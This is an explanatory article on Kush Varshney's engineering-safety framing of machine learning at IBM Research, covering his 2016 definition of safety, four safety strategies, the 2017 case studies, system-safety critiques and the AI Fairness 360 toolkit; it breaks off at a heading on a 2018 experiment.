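# Kush Varshney's engineering-safety framing of machine learning at IBM Research, 2016–2022

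## The 2016 definition: safety as less risk and less epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning programs learn their behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a person. By the mid-2010s, such programs were informing medical diagnoses, loan approvals and prison sentences. Kush Varshney, an electrical engineer at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, found no general account of what it would mean for such a program to be safe, and proposed one in 2016. Varshney's work at the time included forecasting patients' health-care costs and predicting which IBM employees would resign.

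In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) drew on engineering to define safety as the reduction of both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them, which comes from missing knowledge. On this view, standard machine learning addresses the risk but not the epistemic uncertainty.

### What a learning algorithm minimizes

In supervised learning, a developer starts with past cases, each with features *x* (such as a patient's age and test results) and a label *y* (whether the patient turned out to have the disease). The algorithm searches a set of candidate functions for one, *h*, that predicts *y* from *x*. It compares candidates using a loss function *L*, which measures how bad a prediction is given the true label.

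The risk of *h* is its expected loss over all the cases it could meet, each weighted by its probability density *f*:

$$R(h)=\iint L\big(h(x),\,y\big)\;f(x,y)\;dx\,dy$$

Nobody knows *f*. The developer has only *m* training examples, and so computes the average loss on those, the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(h)=\frac{L\big(h(x_1),\,y_1\big)+L\big(h(x_2),\,y_2\big)+\dots+L\big(h(x_m),\,y_m\big)}{m}$$

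If a model predicts hospital stays of 4, 6 and 9 days and the patients actually stay 5, 6 and 7, the squared-error losses are 1, 0 and 4, and the empirical risk is their average, 5/3, or about 1.67. Empirical risk minimization chooses the *h* with the lowest empirical risk. Theory supports this because the average loss on the training examples approaches the true risk as *m* grows, provided the set of candidates isn't too complex. With few examples, a complicated *h* can fit by accident, so a refinement called structural risk minimization restricts or penalizes complexity.

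All of this assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on, and that the average is what matters.

### The definition and where it came from

The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson had spent years studying what engineers mean by safety. In *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), they listed 24 principles from the safety literature, sorted them into four categories, and argued that the difference between risk and uncertainty helps explain what the principles are for.

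Their definition starts with a system's outcomes, to which society assigns costs, sometimes with difficulty. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold of severity. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, uses roulette as an example of risk, because the odds can be calculated, and choosing between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. Uncertainty is epistemic if the missing knowledge could be obtained in principle, even if gathering it is hopeless in practice.

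Because of the threshold, a model with a higher average loss can still be the safer one. Suppose two models each run on 1,000 cases. The first makes 100 errors with a loss of 1 each, and the second makes a single error with a loss of 50. The second model has the lower average loss, 0.05 against 0.1. But if harm begins at a loss of 10, the first model has caused no harm and is safer. Varshney leaves open where the threshold should be and who should set it.

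The meaning of "risk" also shifts. In the safety definition it is the expected cost of harm to people, while in the learning formula it is expected loss, which is usually a measure of prediction error. Varshney grants that risk minimization "captures the risk component of safety", but that holds only if the loss function tracks harm to people, and one of the paper's criticisms is that it does not.

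Varshney acknowledges in the paper that the definition and the four categories of safety strategy he goes on to apply come from Möller and Hansson. His new step was to compare risk minimization with the definition and identify what risk minimization leaves out. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer treatment that a journal published the following year, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) similarly describe the contribution as the first precise form, for machine learning, of a definition that already existed for engineering in general.

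### Four complaints against risk minimization

Varshney's first complaint is that training data may come from the wrong distribution. If a hospital buys a model trained on another hospital's patients, the model's low average loss applies to those patients and may not hold for the buyer's. Statisticians can correct for a known mismatch, but in Varshney's harder case nobody can find out which distribution the examples came from, so the mismatch can't be corrected.

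Even when training data comes from the right distribution, it may not include rare combinations of features. The model still makes predictions for them, and those predictions depend entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the set of candidate functions. A linear model will extend its line into the empty region, and a decision tree will extend a flat step. Nobody can tell from the training data which is right, and errors in that region barely affect the average loss because so few cases fall there.

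The third complaint is that some systems make few predictions. The theory's guarantee of good behavior applies to the average over endless cases, but a clinic might use a model on ten patients. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of at least one error in ten predictions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single error makes the observed rate 10%, five times the true one. Over a million predictions, the observed rate would almost certainly be between 1.95% and 2.05%.

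This warning about averages is fair, but it fits poorly in a paper about epistemic uncertainty. In the example the error rate is known exactly, so the number of errors follows a known distribution, like the number of sixes in ten throws of a die. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness that more knowledge would not remove, and it counts as risk under the paper's own definitions. The problem becomes epistemic only if one also doesn't know what sort of patients the ten will be. Varshney raises that version later, as a reason to look at a model's maximum error when it will serve only a handful of people.

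Finally, the loss function usually takes two inputs, the prediction and the truth, and returns an abstract distance between them. It counts a missed infection the same in a healthy twenty-year-old as in someone whose immune system has failed, although the harm differs. A loss that tracked harm would need the features *x* as a third input. People also disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. A loan applicant wants approval whatever the odds of repayment, society wants the system to treat groups fairly, and the lender wants to approve only those likely to repay, which is the preference the usual loss function reflects.

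### Type A and Type B

Varshney divides machine learning applications into two types. In Type A, predictions support decisions that can change a person's life, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In Type B, the stakes are low and the scale is huge, as when a streaming service chooses how far to compress the next few seconds of video or a web portal picks its top story. Varshney says minimizing risk is enough for Type B.

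Varshney introduced the labels a year before the safety definition, in *Data Science of the People, for the People, by the People* (2015), to dispute a view then held by Claudia Perlich, chief scientist of the advertising firm Dstillery. She thought advertising was the ideal place to find out what works in data science before applying the lessons to medicine. Varshney thought the lessons wouldn't transfer, because someone who works only on advertisements never has to comply with a fairness law or explain a prediction to a doctor. Average error is also a sensible target over billions of clicks, but a patient gets one prediction, so the worst case matters.

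The 2015 version also required Type A to have a human decision-maker in the loop and Type B to have none. A self-driving car fits neither type, because the stakes are high and no human decides. The 2016 paper instead defines the types by consequence and scale. Varshney and Alemzadeh replace the two types with three groups of applications, one of which can include self-driving cars.

Varshney's bolder claim is that developers face more uncertainty in applications that can do more damage. He concedes that there is "no a priori reason" for this but says it turns out to be true. He supports the claim with a handful of examples on each side. It is an informal observation, since nobody counted applications or measured the uncertainty in any of them.

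High-stakes applications tend to have less data. One possible reason is that experiments and data collection are more restricted. A web portal can show random headlines to a million visitors to see what happens, but a court cannot sentence people at random. Privacy law restricts medical records because they are sensitive. There are exceptions to this tendency. A large consumer lender makes high-stakes decisions and has data on millions of past loans, though it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A new website recommending films to its first hundred users has low stakes and hardly any data.

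The news portal is a doubtful example for another reason. Varshney classifies it as Type B by considering the cost of one error at a time, but the definition also lets society attach costs to sets of events. A billion headline choices that all lean the same way might do considerable harm, even though one badly chosen headline does little.

### Should uncertainty be separate from risk at all?

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, would reject the definition's second half as redundant. They hold that a person who doesn't know the odds still has some degree of belief, which shows in the bets that person would accept and which new evidence revises by a fixed rule. All uncertainty can then be expressed as probability, and a safe system is one with low expected harm. Varshney says in one sentence that some decision theorists hold this position and that the paper will keep the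 distinction between risk and uncertainty anyway. His article with Alemzadeh repeats the sentence almost word for word, and neither paper argues for keeping the distinction.

Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, according to the official calculation. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error.

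A Bayesian can answer with arithmetic. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000. That gives 0.01 expected lives saved, at $1 billion per life. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken, in which case the ship has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking. Expected lives saved rise to about 1, the price falls to about $10 million per life, and the lifeboats look like a reasonable purchase to the Bayesian too. But the 1% and the 1 in 10 have no evidence behind them, and the conclusion depends on them. The two camps disagree about whether it helps to write such numbers down, and Hansson would rather add the barrier without them.

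Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make a more technical objection to the Bayesian view in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52. Someone with no reason to favor any card would give the same chance for an unknown deck, which might have cards missing or duplicated, so the figure alone doesn't show whether it comes from knowledge or ignorance. They propose that a model output a set of probability distributions, which is wide when the model has little information. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, models of this kind were better at detecting unfamiliar images than Bayesian and ensemble rivals. These results support the methods but don't refute Bayesianism, since a Bayesian can put a probability distribution over possible decks and revise it as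 cards are drawn. Manchingal and colleagues accept that layered models of this sort can represent ignorance, though only with heavy computation.

The definition separates risk from uncertainty but provides no rule for trading one off against the other. For example, one diagnostic model might have an error rate of 2%, with its makers confident that the true figure is between 1.8% and 2.2%. Another might have a best estimate of 1.5%, but because it was trained on patients from another country, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%. The first has less uncertainty and the second has a lower estimated risk, so the goal of reducing both doesn't determine which is safer. Hansson's remark that less uncertainty keeps risks "within stricter bounds" suggests comparing upper limits, a reasonable rule that would favor the first model but isn't part of the definition.

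### Can anyone measure it?

The definition also gives no measure of epistemic uncertainty, and work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this is more than an oversight. Even the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can depend on what the observer knows. A coin toss looks random to most people, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model of the situation.

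Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) found in *Position* that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another in a simple case, where a model has ruled out every hypothesis about a yes-or-no question except that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses consider it to be at its maximum here. Others define it by the number of hypotheses left and consider it close to zero, because only two remain out of infinitely many. Anyone trying to minimize epistemic uncertainty would therefore have to choose a definition first.

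In practice, estimates of the two uncertainties are also strongly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. At the top of that range, the two scores rank cases in almost the same order. The problem might lie more with today's estimators than with the concept. Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms are useful for choosing which training data to collect, provided researchers say which definition they mean.

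A proof by Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, bears directly on Varshney's first two complaints. The standard measure splits the total uncertainty about an answer *Y*, given data *D* and a hidden fact *J*, like this:

$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid D)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{H(Y\mid J,D)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(J;Y\mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and *I* is mutual information, the amount that learning *J* would reveal about *Y*. In a hospital version of Young's example, all the training records come from hospital 0, where each result is a fair coin flip. At hospital 1, every result equals *J*, which is either 0 or 1 with equal chance. A model predicting a result at hospital 1 has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic because knowing *J* would remove it. A billion more records from hospital 0 would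 not reduce that uncertainty, but one record from hospital 1 would eliminate it.

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. Young shows that this definition and the standard measure can't both be right. Varshney's older wording holds up fairly well because it refers to knowledge obtainable in principle, without specifying the source. But it is too vague to help an engineer decide whether to collect more data or different data.

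Young also tested ensembles, a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in which developers train several networks from different random starts and measure how much their predictions disagree. In a noisier version of the example, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 (in natural units, where one bit is 0.693), but the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training. All eight had learned to predict even odds, so their predictions matched despite containing no information about the answer. The proof behind this result assumes that training drives every network to the same best prediction, which doesn't always happen. Still, the result means that agreement in an empty region is weak evidence of safety.

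The distinction between kinds of uncertainty seems to matter less for an immediate decision than for improving a system later. Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Business*, advise that total uncertainty is usually what counts for a decision. In their example, a self-driving car should hand control back to the driver whether a strange object or sudden snow makes it uncertain. This advice is less useful to the team that has to improve the car the next day, because they need to know which kind of uncertainty caused the handover.

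The measure is even harder to apply to language models, the systems behind chatbots. It depends on disagreement among plausible models, but a company typically deploys a single trained model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the epistemic term is then zero by construction, so the formula counts any uncertainty from missing knowledge as noise. Some researchers try to isolate the noise by rewording a question and watching how the answers vary. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) objects that variation alone doesn't show whether the question is ambiguous ("Who won the championship in 2024?") or the model lacks the fact.

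Conversation also blurs the two categories. Kirchhof and colleagues note that when a user leaves out a detail, the resulting uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot must answer immediately but reducible if it can ask a question. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) therefore replaces the categories with three sources of uncertainty: ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in the model's choice of words. These at least suggest different fixes. An engineer who applied the standard formula to a deployed chatbot would calculate an epistemic uncertainty of exactly zero, and could conclude that one of the 2016 definition's two requirements for safety had been met.

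## Four engineering strategies and the 2017 case studies

Engineers often guard against uncertainty they can't measure. A bridge designer who doesn't know how heavy future trucks will be makes the bridge stronger than today's trucks require. Möller and Hansson had sorted strategies like this into four categories, and in 2016 Varshney looked for a machine learning version of each. In a 2017 article in the journal *Big Data*, Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer who had studied accidents with surgical robots, revised the four strategies and discussed them in five areas of application.

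### Removing the hazard

Inherently safe design means removing a hazard from a system instead of controlling it. An airship built without hydrogen, for example, doesn't need equipment to stop the gas from igniting.

In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern that holds in the training data but fails in use. Complex models such as neural networks pick up these patterns because doing so improves accuracy on the data at hand, and this is hard to detect from outside. Varshney suggests two ways to keep them out. Developers can require a model that people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, and delete any rule that looks like a quirk of the data. They can also drop features that don't cause the outcome. Both restrictions may lower measured accuracy. Varshney accepts this because the usual accuracy test draws on the same distribution as the training data, so a model can score well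 by relying on the same quirks.

A popular alternative is to train an opaque model and explain its predictions afterwards with a second method. In an IBM report of October 2016, an earlier version of the article, Varshney and Alemzadeh wrote that this isn't inherently safe design. They added the reason in the 2017 version: "the interpretation is not the decision rule that is actually used". An explanation can therefore omit the pattern that later causes harm. But the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's research agenda, compares such explanations to software debuggers, in that they help developers find false correlations but take a lot of labor.

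The airship comparison overstates the safety of readable models. Leaving out hydrogen rules out a hydrogen fire, but a readable list of rules removes no hazard until somebody finds a bad rule and deletes it, so it is more like an inspection. Dropping non-causal features is closer to leaving out hydrogen, provided the developer knows what the causes are. The National Academies committee notes that methods for learning causes often need controlled interventions, which may be hard to arrange where mistakes are dangerous.

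### Keeping a reserve

If a beam breaks at 30 tons and its designer intended it to carry 10, it has a safety factor of 3 and a safety margin of 20 tons. For the machine learning version, Varshney uses the symbol θ for whatever the developer doesn't know about the conditions of use, such as how common a disease will be among a hospital's patients. *R*(*h*,θ) is the risk of model *h* under condition θ, and *R*\*(θ) is the lowest risk that a developer who knew θ could have achieved. There are two rules for choosing *h*:

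$$\min_h\,\max_\theta\,\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_h\,\max_\theta\,\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

The ratio rule finds each model's worst ratio across all conditions, then picks the model whose worst ratio is lowest. The difference rule does the same with differences. Neither rule needs a probability for each condition, which makes both suitable for epistemic uncertainty.

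The two rules can disagree, as in this invented example:

| | Risk under condition 1 | Risk under condition 2 | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 0.05 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 0.04 |

The ratio rule picks A and the difference rule picks B. Suppose the risk is the share of patients misdiagnosed. B misdiagnoses 30 more patients per thousand than A under condition 1, and A misdiagnoses 80 more than B under condition 2. The ratio rule still picks A because B's 90 errors are 1.8 times the 50 that nobody could have avoided. Neither paper explains when to use which rule. If the loss counts people harmed, the difference rule seems better because it counts the avoidable victims.

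The analogy with the beam is also loose. A beam's reserve is the margin between normal use and collapse, so a larger reserve is safer, whereas these formulas measure how far a model falls short of the best possible model, so a smaller value is better. A model can score well on them and still be dangerous. If even the best possible model would misdiagnose 40% of patients, a model that matched it would have a perfect ratio of 1.

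The National Academies committee uses an absolute standard, under which a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. It proposes training models to stay below that level across a range of conditions. With a tolerance of 0.25, model B would pass and model A would fail. The committee also warns that a single model built to withstand every condition may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggests combining several models or switching between them as conditions change. All of these methods protect only against conditions that somebody thought to include.

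### Fairness as a safety factor

Varshney extends the safety factor to fairness by proposing that the risk of harm to a protected group, such as a race or gender, should be no more than a set multiple of the risk to everyone else. The 2016 paper bases this limit on the four-fifths rule, a guideline for detecting discrimination. Under that rule, the rate of favorable outcomes in the disadvantaged group should be at least 4/5 of the rate in the advantaged group.

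But Varshney's formula compares harms, and a minimum of 4/5 on a ratio of harms has the wrong effect. If a model harms 30% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else, the ratio is 3 and the model passes easily. In fact no amount of extra harm to the protected group would make it fail. If the model harms 7% of the protected group and 10% of everyone else, the ratio is 0.7 and the rule forbids it. The mistake was still there in the October 2016 report. In the 2017 text, Varshney and Alemzadeh replaced the minimum of 4/5 with a maximum of 5/4:

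$$\frac{\displaystyle\int_{\mathcal{X}_p}\!\int_{\mathcal{Y}} L\big(x,h(x),y\big)\,f(x,y)\,dy\,dx}{\displaystyle\int_{\mathcal{X}_u}\!\int_{\mathcal{Y}} L\big(x,h(x),y\big)\,f(x,y)\,dy\,dx}\;\le\;\frac{5}{4}$$

Here 𝒳ₚ contains the protected group and 𝒳ᵤ everyone else. The loss takes the features *x* as an input, which addresses Varshney's complaint that ordinary loss functions do not.

The correction fixes the direction, but the ratio still depends on the size of each group. Because *f* covers the whole population, each integral equals a group's average harm multiplied by its share of the population. Suppose the protected group is 10% of the population, and the model again harms 30% of its members and 10% of everyone else. The top integral is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the bottom one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The ratio is 1/3, so the model passes even though members of the protected group face three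 times the risk. Dividing each integral by its group's share of the population would solve this, and the surrounding text suggests that this was the intended definition.

Even then, a lender can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still exceed the limit on harms. Suppose it approves 90% of one group and 80% of the other. The approval ratio is 0.89, which satisfies the rule. If refusal is the harm, the harm rates are 10% and 20%, and their ratio of 2 is far over the limit of 5/4.

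### Failing safely

A fuse fails in a way that protects the house. The closest equivalent in a classifier is the reject option, where the model makes no prediction and passes the case to a person. Developers usually set it to trigger near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one answer to the other.

That works where there are plenty of training examples, because cases near the boundary are mixed, but it goes wrong where data are sparse. For example, a model might diagnose a disease from one blood reading, with training patients between 0 and 10 and a boundary at 5. A standard formula (logistic regression with a slope of 1) gives a patient at 5.2 a 55% chance of disease, so it is sensible to refer that patient to a doctor. A patient at 13 gets a probability of 99.97%, but no training patient had a reading above 10, so this confidence comes entirely from the model's inductive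 bias.

Varshney's remedy is to send every case with a rare combination of features to a person, however high the model's confidence. Rare cases are easy to detect when the input is a single blood reading, but hard when it is a photograph. The National Academies committee points out that every image is far from every other image when compared pixel by pixel, so it is unclear what it would mean for the training data to cover a new one. Referral also takes time, and for systems that act within milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh see no option except something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable manner.

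### Safeguards outside the model

Procedural safeguards are protections such as audits, training and posted warnings. The papers add two for machine learning. Software can guide nonspecialists through choosing training data and setting up tests, where subtle mistakes can later cause harm. Developers can also publish their code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards. Outsiders need both because a model's behavior depends as much on its data as on its code.

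Open data can put people's privacy at risk. The 2016 paper mentions this only in its conclusion, where Varshney lists the privacy risk of releasing records about individuals as a safety issue in its own right. A hospital that tried to reduce other hazards by publishing its patient records for auditors would put those patients' privacy at risk.

### Surgical robots and a car crash

In the 2017 text, three groups of applications replace Type A and Type B: cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery; decision sciences, where models advise people on important decisions; and data products, such as web advertising.

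Surgical robots are the first example. An operation has too many possible outcomes to list, so the article proposes learning from past accidents which ones are harmful. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues had already done this work in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016). They wrote a program to extract reports about surgical robots from a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. They found 10,624 reports for 2000–2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats this as the most comprehensive data on the subject.

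The robots may not have caused all 144 deaths. Of the 86 death reports the researchers read, half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, and nearly a third gave little or no information about the cause. The counts are also too low, since hospitals' own studies found malfunctions in an average of 3% of procedures, over six times the rate in the FDA data. The robots only carried out surgeons' commands, so the data can show which outcomes a future learning robot should avoid, but not how often it would cause them.

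The study also shows the drawbacks of failing safely. Of the reports, 536 involved system errors, which the robot's safety mechanisms raise when they detect a fault. In 330 of these cases the team switched to surgery without the robot, and in 133 they rescheduled the operation. Stopping when a patient is already under anesthesia may be the least bad option and still not be safe.

In its discussion of self-driving cars, the article misidentifies the person killed in a crash. It says that a car in "auto-pilot mode" failed to brake for a truck, "leading to the death of the truck driver". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the person who died near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016 was the driver of the car, a Tesla. The truck driver was unhurt. The October 2016 version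 had said that the collision with a truck led to "the death of its driver", and someone probably introduced the error while trying to make that phrase clearer.

A more serious problem is that Varshney and Alemzadeh attribute the crash to "extremely rare circumstances", including a high white truck against a bright sky. That makes it look like a case of epistemic uncertainty, in which the system met something its makers could hardly have foreseen. But trucks turn across highways every day, and the NTSB found that Tesla hadn't designed the system to detect vehicles crossing its path. No manufacturer that regulators contacted said its automatic brakes could handle such crossings, and in track tests neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to them.

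Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, only on suitable roads, but the software let them use it elsewhere. The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation, which the system's design permitted. One of its recommendations was that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. This restriction would have been a good example of inherently safe design, and it doesn't involve interpretability or causal features.

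### Resignations, loans and advertisements

The best case for readable models is one that Varshney and colleagues built at IBM to predict which employees would resign within six months. They insisted on a decision tree converted into rules. When they read the rules, they noticed that some depended on contracts that obliged employees of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. That pattern predicted past resignations well but wouldn't hold in future. One employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else in the data, so that case was sent to a person for review.

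This shows that reading a model can expose a bad pattern. The article doesn't report how much the predictions improved afterwards, or whether someone examining an opaque model with explanation software would have found the same pattern. A wrong guess about who will resign also may not be severe enough to count as a harm under the definition.

The other decision-science case was about loans for solar panels in rural India. Applicants' surnames strongly indicated their religion and caste. Including surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the system less fair, though the article gives no fairness figures. Other features can carry the same information, so the article recommends a safety margin on the model's accuracy across groups as well as leaving surnames out. The cases illustrate the framework but don't test it, because none of them compares a system that used one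 of the strategies with a similar system that didn't.

Data products get the least attention, because Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude them from safety almost entirely. If someone sees an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one and ends up worse off years later, they "do not view such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence as a safety issue". But the definition of safety depends only on how severe an outcome is, and delay doesn't make it less severe. As with the news portal's headlines, small effects can also add up if advertisers consistently show better jobs to men. Varshney returned to data products in the 2022 textbook, with the example of filter bubbles.

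### Safety as a property of the whole system

The crash in Florida also supports a broader objection to the framework. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found the field of system safety, which studies how accidents arise from interactions among machines, people and organizations. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, uses her example of a gas tank. Thicker walls make a tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early can make even a thin-walled tank safe. The chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

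In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test. But if officers already make more arrests in certain neighborhoods, those arrests become the data for the next version and the bias returns, which no formula applied only to the model would detect.

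A better component can even make a system more dangerous. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 10 of every 100 sick patients, and a careful doctor catches 9 of them, leaving one. An improved model misses only 4, but the doctor has come to trust it and catches 2, so twice as many patients go undiagnosed. A developer using Varshney's reserve formulas would favor the second model, because the formulas omit the doctor and *h* is the only thing the developer can choose in them.

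Varshney and Alemzadeh's partial answer is that machine learning models are components of larger "socio-technical systems", and safety can come from parts of the system outside the algorithm. Referring cases to a person, training users and simulating accidents are examples. The surgical-robot study, which Leveson co-authored, found that accidents often had several causes. In one case, an electronic fault, poor training and possibly a surgeon's decision to operate the camera by hand contributed to a patient's injury.

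The objection therefore applies more to the mathematics than to the definition, which covers harmful outcomes whatever their cause. But the papers are most specific in their mathematics, and they offer no procedure for finding hazards in a whole system. Leveson's tradition has one, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Varshney acknowledged part of this gap in 2016, writing that future work should examine the parts of a system beyond its predictions. Dobbe warned in the 2022 chapter that it would be naive to expect system-safety methods to transfer easily to AI, because AI systems are so flexible.

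Dobbe has since made the same criticism of the whole field. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, and argues that the prevailing approach mistakes model reliability for safety. In Dobbe's view, engineers can design safety into systems but "never solely into AI models".

The National Academies committee partly supports both sides. It wants more research on several problems that Varshney raised in 2016, including models that fail when the distribution changes, reliance on non-causal patterns and poor estimates of uncertainty. But it doubts that better models will be enough. An error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards set failure rates below one in a billion for some critical subsystems. The committee considers that gap essentially impossible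 to close through statistical learning alone, and calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. It adds that methods for evaluating a complete system in the setting where people will use it have hardly begun to appear.

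## AI Fairness 360: fairness methods as software, 2018 onward

In September 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free Python toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in machine learning models. IBM Research's announcement, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, describes it as a summer project by researchers in India and the United States. Varshney wrote the announcement, according to TOP500's *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias*. He also co-wrote the technical paper, *AI Fairness 360* by Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), which has 18 authors.

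Varshney's own papers link fairness to the 2016 definition of safety by treating fairness as a kind of safety reserve. The main text of the AI Fairness 360 paper doesn't argue from that definition. Varshney's (2020) slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, assign the safety and fairness work to different stages of one project. They cite the 2017 safety article on sensitive features such as surnames, which a developer deals with while preparing the data, and the toolkit for the modeling that follows.

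Several open-source fairness libraries already existed, but many could only detect bias. Bellamy and colleagues wanted a package that could also reduce it and that working data scientists would find familiar. They collected nine published algorithms, including optimized pre-processing, which Varshney had helped develop.

### From a table of decisions to a measure of bias

A developer loads a table of past decisions and marks the protected attribute (such as race, gender or caste), the historically advantaged group, and the favorable outcome. The toolkit's metrics then compare the groups. The paper counts 71 metrics, but some measure accuracy or how much an algorithm has changed the data. Components called explainers give a metric's meaning and ideal value, though in the first release they did little more than print the result with a description. Each algorithm takes in a dataset and returns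 a changed one, so a developer can measure bias before and after, or swap one method for another.

The metrics can give conflicting results. Suppose 50 advantaged and 50 disadvantaged people apply for loans, and a lender approves 30 of the advantaged applicants and 20 of the disadvantaged ones. The disparate impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate (40%) by the advantaged group's (60%), is 0.67. But if the lender approved everyone who would have repaid and no one else, the equal opportunity difference is zero, because it compares approval rates only among people who would have repaid, and that rate is 100% in both groups.

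A public dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was about which fairness metric was right. Bellamy and colleagues note that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once and leave the choice of metric to the user.

### Correcting before, during or after training

Reweighing corrects the training data before any model learns from it. In the loan example, half of all applicants got approval and half belong to each group. If approval had nothing to do with group, there would be 25 people in each combination of group and decision. Reweighing divides that expected number by the actual one:

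| Group and decision | People | Expected | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, approved | 30 | 25 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Advantaged, denied | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Disadvantaged, approved | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Disadvantaged, denied | 30 | 25 | 0.83 | 25 |

Both weighted approval rates are now 50%, and the ratio is 1. Nobody's record has changed. The weights only affect how much each person counts toward the average loss that the learning algorithm minimizes:

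$$\hat{R}_w(h)=\frac{w_1L\big(h(x_1),y_1\big)+w_2L\big(h(x_2),y_2\big)+\dots+w_mL\big(h(x_m),y_m\big)}{m}$$

The paper uses an example from US census data, in which women were about 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income. Reweighing cut the gap to almost zero in the training records, and the same weights cut it from 20.2 points to 1.2 in records held back for testing. Those figures describe the weighted records. A model trained on them can still favor one group, because other features may carry the same information. Reweighing also assumes that the original gap was unfair. If the lender's 50 approvals matched the 50 people who would repay, the method would train the model to discount a true pattern.

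Adversarial debiasing works during training. One model learns to predict the outcome while a second learns to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. Training rewards the first model for accurate predictions and for errors by the second.

After training, a developer can still change the model's predictions, which is the only option for someone who has bought a closed model. The toolkit's reject option classification does this, but it differs from the reject option in Varshney's safety papers. The papers' version passes uncertain cases to a person, while the toolkit's algorithm decides them automatically, in favor of the disadvantaged group. If the cutoff for loan approval is 0.5 and the uncertain band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a disadvantaged applicant who scores 0.45 gets the loan and an advantaged applicant who scores 0.55 doesn't. A developer who chose this algorithm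 because of its name, hoping to make a system fail safely, would remove human review from the cases that most need it.

The toolkit's disparate impact ratio is also easy to confuse with the 5/4 limit that Varshney and Alemzadeh set on harm. The ratio compares favorable outcomes, not harms, so a model that passes the four-fifths rule may still lack the safety reserve they described in 2017.

### The 2018 experiment

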